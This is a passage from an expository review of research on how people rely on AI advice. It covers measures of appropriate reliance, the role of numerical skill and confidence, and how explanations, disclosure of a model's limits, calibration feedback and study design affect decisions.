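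The two ratios have to be read together. A doctor who always switched would score 1 and 0, one who never switched would score 0 and 1, and one who tossed a coin would score about 0.5 on each. Each pair adds up to 1 because none of these doctors distinguishes good advice from bad. The doctor in the example switches 60% of the time when the model is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, so her ratios are 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3. The difference of 30 percentage points between her switching rates measures how well she tells good advice from bad.

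Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good results. The doctor gets 19 of these 30 scans right, but she would have got 20 right by always switching. She can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but she switches too rarely given that the model is right in most of their disagreements.

People can also rely on a model more when it is wrong than when it is right. In the class-imbalance experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people using the unbalanced model switched to its right answers 12% of the time but gave up their own right answers 25% of the time.

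The ratios are reliable only when they are based on many cases. The doctor's second ratio comes from 10 scans, so one different decision would change it by 0.1. Comparing people is also difficult, because a more skilled doctor makes fewer mistakes at first, and her mistakes are probably on harder scans.

### Four combinations of skill and confidence

People can be high or low in numerical skill and high or low in numerical self-confidence, which gives four groups. No published study seems to have measured these groups' reliance on a model, so the mistakes each group might make are hypothetical.

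Suppose a model is right in 75 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. On their own, skilled people would be right in 85 cases and unskilled people in 55. When they disagree with the model, confident people switch 30% of the time and unconfident people switch 80% of the time. Assume also that people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and that nobody can tell good advice from bad.

| Skill | Confidence | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Right decisions |
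|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 8 | 6 | 82 |
| High | Low | 2 | 17 | 77 |
| Low | High | 24 | 4 | 61 |
| Low | Low | 7 | 11 | 71 |

For example, an unskilled person is wrong while the model is right in about 34 of 100 cases (0.45 × 0.75 × 100). If she is confident, she rejects the model's advice in 70% of those, or about 24 cases.

On this hypothesis, confident people with low skill tend to rely on the model too little, and skilled people with low confidence tend to rely on it too much. Unskilled people who lack confidence also accept bad advice, but deferring is a fairly good policy for them because the model is right more often than they are. Skilled, confident people make the fewest mistakes, though they still reject some good advice.

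Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that people who are good with numbers are better at the task, but Dzieżyk and colleagues found no sign of this in the Polish studies of maths scores. The second is that people with high numerical self-confidence switch less, but the only direct estimate, from the same research, was too imprecise to show whether they do.

The closest evidence for any of the four groups comes from an experiment by He and colleagues. Participants who overestimated their scores did poorly on logic questions and often rejected good advice. They resemble the group with low skill and high confidence, although it isn't clear that overconfidence made them reject the advice. The experiment doesn't support the prediction that skilled people with low confidence give up their own right answers too easily, because participants who underestimated their scores were the best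 at keeping theirs. There seems to be no direct evidence for the other two groups.

There is better evidence that mismatched confidence harms single decisions. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether each of 20 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants rated their confidence before they saw a model's prediction, and some also saw the model's confidence. When people in this second group disagreed with the model, they made more final errors if they had been sure and wrong, or unsure and right, than if their confidence had matched their accuracy. We would expect this if people use their confidence to decide whether to switch to the model's answer. But one person can be overconfident about one case and underconfident about the next, so the result doesn't show that the four combinations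 of confidence and accuracy are four types of people.

### More agreement with a model that is usually right

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose without a clear improvement in people's ability to tell when the model was right and when it was wrong. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings, each with a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose listings so that the verdict was right 75% of the time.

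One group saw only the overall verdict. The other groups also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

| Information shown | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
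| Plus both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Accuracy, which Mishra and colleagues also call appropriate reliance, rose by about 5 percentage points from the first group to the last (p = 0.011). Discrimination, the gap between how often participants followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, barely changed, from 11.6 points in the first group to 12.8 in the last. Participants in the last group mostly agreed with the model more often, and always agreeing would have given 75% accuracy.

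The benefit therefore depended on the model being accurate. If people had behaved the same way with a model that was right half the time, their accuracy would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. With a model that was right 25% of the time, their accuracy would have fallen from 49.8% to 45.9%.

The study doesn't rule out a useful improvement in discrimination. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from about −9 to 11 points. Participants also saw the advice from the start, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios require decisions made before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate them for this study.

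People seem to have treated agreement between the two separate verdicts as proof that the model was right. When the verdicts matched, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had made the model equally accurate whether or not the verdicts matched, so a match was no evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

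### Explanations

Most explanations in this research also seem to increase people's agreement with a model more than their ability to tell when it is right. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations led people to adopt more right advice (relative AI reliance) but had no significant effect on how well they rejected wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

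*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off between relying on a model when it is right and not relying on it when it is wrong. Explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 33% compared with explanations that only listed important features (99% confidence interval). But they lowered relative self-reliance by 1% to 25% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval). There was weak evidence that examples raised relative AI reliance only for people with high ability at the task. This is a reason to test whether numerical skill has a similar effect, though numerical skill is not the same as ability at one task.

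Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after they saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The verbal reasoning experiment had a better result. Students who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 89% of its right answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones. Students who saw only its answer agreed with 63% of the right ones and corrected 28% of the wrong ones. The group that saw explanations was 72.5% accurate, compared with 60% for the model alone, so these students were not simply agreeing more. But the groups were small, and the researchers report identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and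 error correction, which may be a copying mistake.

The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the question. If an explanation identifies an assumption in a passage, a student can look for it there. A used-car buyer who reads that high mileage lowered the model's estimate learns something about how the model reached its price but little about whether that price is fair. Explanations may be more useful when they help people check the answer itself.

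### Disclosure of a model's limits

Telling people about a model's weaknesses might make them more careful, but it could also lead them to reject good advice. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied such disclosure with 418 British adults, who saw predictions from a skin cancer detection model. The display showed a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

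Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. The simplest had no examples, and three others had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fullest also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the patient's skin had not changed. Participants then rated their trust in 15 predictions and estimated how accurate they were.

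Disclosing the limits had a small and inconsistent effect on ratings of individual predictions, and no clear effect on overall trust in the system after adjusting for people's general willingness to trust AI. Ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants didn't learn which predictions were right.

The study can't show whether disclosure improved reliance, because participants rated the predictions but made no diagnoses of their own. It measured calibration as the distance between people's trust and the model's performance on the cases they saw. Someone who rated every prediction 70 out of 100 would look perfectly calibrated if the model was right 70% of the time, even if she couldn't tell a good prediction from a bad one.

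Ventura and colleagues report that the set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introductions did, and suggest that people noticed differences in quality. But this measure of calibration could differ between sets even if people noticed nothing. If everyone had given a trust rating of 70 every time, people whose model was 70% accurate would still have looked better calibrated than people whose model was 50% accurate. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation.

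Telling people more about a model may also fail to change how they use it. Dzieżyk and colleagues found that a description of their model improved accuracy but not use of the model.

### Feedback on people's own confidence

If people knew when their own answers were likely to be wrong, they could switch in those cases and hold firm in others. Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this. They measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For example, suppose a person gives 10 answers with 90% confidence and gets 7 right, then gives 10 with 60% confidence and gets 6 right. Her error is:

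(10/20) × |0.7 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.10

Ma and colleagues first compared three methods for calibrating people's confidence, among 241 people who predicted incomes without AI. One group had to consider why each prediction might be wrong, and another could bet on their predictions. A third group practised on 20 extra cases, learned after each one whether they had been right, and then saw a summary of where they were over- or underconfident. Considering why they might be wrong and getting feedback both improved people's calibration compared with a control group, but betting did not. People found considering why they might be wrong more mentally demanding, so the researchers chose feedback for the next experiment.

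That experiment had 117 participants, who could now see a model's predictions and its confidence. Those who had received feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the model, they more often sided with whichever of them was more confident, although they didn't switch significantly more often overall. This suggests that they were better at telling when to rely on the model, not just more likely to agree with it. Feedback also reduced underreliance and improved accuracy, but did not reduce overreliance.

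The gain in accuracy may have come partly from practice. The feedback group saw the right answers to 20 extra cases, so they may have learned more about who earns a high income. In the earlier experiment, people who had received feedback were more accurate even without AI. The measure of underreliance also counted every wrong final decision after right advice, so it would improve if people made better first predictions. A fairer control group would see the same 20 answers without any information about their confidence.

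He and colleagues tested a tutorial that told people which logic questions they had got wrong and explained why. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate and helped those who had overestimated themselves rely on the AI more appropriately. But people who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately afterwards and got fewer questions right. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI.

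Regression to the mean could produce a similar pattern. People who underestimate their scores have often been lucky on the first set of questions, so they tend to do worse on the second set with or without a tutorial. The tutorial's apparent harm is convincing only if it exceeds the decline among underestimators who had no tutorial. Across the whole sample, the tutorial did not significantly improve reliance or accuracy.

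Using AI might also undo some of the benefit of feedback. In the first event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, confidence was a weaker guide to how complete people's plans were among those who asked for AI advice than among those who didn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may already have differed.

Feedback can also teach people how to interpret a model's confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence and immediately learned whether the AI had been right, over 50 trials. Their accuracy, discrimination and calibration improved. But many users never get such prompt feedback. A patient who takes tablets because of a 12% risk of heart disease may wait ten years without learning whether she needed them.

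### Showing who is more likely to be right

A system can estimate how likely people are to be right, instead of teaching them to judge this themselves. *Who Should I Trust*, by Ma and colleagues, tested this in an earlier income-prediction experiment. Participants predicted 20 incomes alone, and the system inferred the rules they seemed to be using, such as predicting a high income for people with many years of education. Participants could correct these rules. For each new case, the system estimated how likely the participant was to be right by applying the rules to similar people with known incomes.

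The system used these estimates in three ways. One group saw the estimated chances of being right for themselves and the model. A second group had to decide before seeing the model's answer whenever their own chance was better. For a third group, the system hid the model's answer in those cases and showed only an explanation.

| Group | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
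| Both chances shown | 75.8% |
| Decide first when more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| Model's answer hidden when person more likely to be right | 75.4% |

The model alone was right 70% of the time, so all three groups did better than either people or the model alone. Compared with people who saw only the model's confidence, they also agreed less with the model's wrong answers, though the difference was not quite significant for the group who saw both chances (p = 0.07). Their agreement with right answers did not differ significantly, so they seem to have been better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

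But only the second group's accuracy was significantly higher than that of the people who saw the model's confidence (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for the other two). Hiding the model's answer also partly makes the decision for people, so it doesn't show that they learned to recognise bad advice. The method needs a large set of similar cases with known answers and a reasonable guess at each user's rules. About a quarter of the people who saw the estimates doubted that the system could judge their ability.

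Making people decide before they see the model's advice can also help, even without an estimate of their chances of being right. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance. But people who stop to think may also reject more good advice.

### Presenting the meaning of a number

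Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that designers should give a number's meaning along with the number. In Ma and colleagues' 2024 materials, the model was right in 9 of 10 cases when its confidence was high and 6 of 10 when it was low. A screen could add "right in about 9 of 10 cases like this" to a high-confidence prediction and "only slightly better than a coin toss" to a low-confidence one.

Showing people the model's confidence could help them decide when to switch to its answer. Suppose the model is right in 9 of 10 cases when its confidence is high and 6 of 10 when it is low, while a person would be right in 7 of 10 cases of each kind. She would get 14 of the 20 right alone and 15 by always following the model. If she followed it only when its confidence was high, she would get 16. In the experiment, people who saw the model's confidence as a bare percentage had less overreliance but more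 underreliance than people who didn't, and were not significantly more accurate. They seem to have become more cautious about following the model in general.

No one has tested whether adding the meaning would have worked better. Counts can make the arithmetic easier, but the reader still has to compare the model's chance with her own. A label helps people tell good advice from bad only if it changes with the quality of the advice. Calling every prediction "reliable" would probably just make people agree more. A label can also make a value judgement for the user. A patient who dreads side effects might reasonably refuse tablets at a 12% risk, but the words "high risk" could push her to take them. It is safer to explain what the figure means and leave the decision to her.

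### Could raising confidence or skill alone do harm?

Raising the confidence of people with poor numerical skills could plausibly do harm. In the hypothetical table, the number of right decisions unskilled people make falls from 71 to 61 when they become more confident, because they reject more good advice from a model that is better than they are. Peters and colleagues likewise found that confidence went with worse outcomes among people with low numerical skill. But neither the table nor that finding shows that a confidence-building programme would make people use models badly. The values-affirmation experiment, which seems to have protected students' confidence, didn't measure reliance.

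The case that skill without confidence does harm is much weaker. In the table, unskilled people who lack confidence make 71 right decisions, and raising only their skill increases this to 77. They still give up too many right answers, and raising their confidence as well would increase the total to 82.

Anna, the doctor in the earlier example, benefited from her confidence because she was more confident when she was right. Training should therefore let people practise, find out which of their answers were wrong and compare their record with the model's. Encouraging everyone to trust their own judgement would not give them the information they need.

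### What user studies should measure

Researchers who want to know how numeracy affects reliance should give people a numeracy test and the ability half of the Subjective Numeracy Scale (SNS), then analyse the scores separately. They should ideally ask for the self-ratings first, since struggling with a hard test could lower them. To test the four combinations of high and low skill and confidence, they need to include an interaction between the two in the analysis. Detecting a simple correlation of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 194 people, and detecting a modest interaction will usually take many more.

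Ventura and colleagues gave participants a five-question test of AI knowledge, but the test's reliability was low (0.38). A weak link between its scores and trust would therefore be little evidence about whether knowledge matters for trust.

Researchers should test people's understanding as well as ask them about it. They could show participants a model's output and ask how many of 100 similar people will fall ill, or which of two predictions deserves more caution. They should also compare people's ratings of their own calibration with their measured calibration. In the 2024 comparison of three training methods, the control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who received feedback rated theirs.

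Reliance should be measured by behaviour for the same reason. In Sun's study, people's reports of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

The best studies would use a judge–advisor design and include many cases where the model is wrong. Researchers could then report both ratios and the number of cases behind each. They could also vary the model's accuracy between groups, because a remedy that only raises agreement will help when the model is good and do harm when it is bad.

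A final set of cases without AI would show what people can do alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ greatly in how well they understand it. One of them may miss a later mistake by the model that the other could find.
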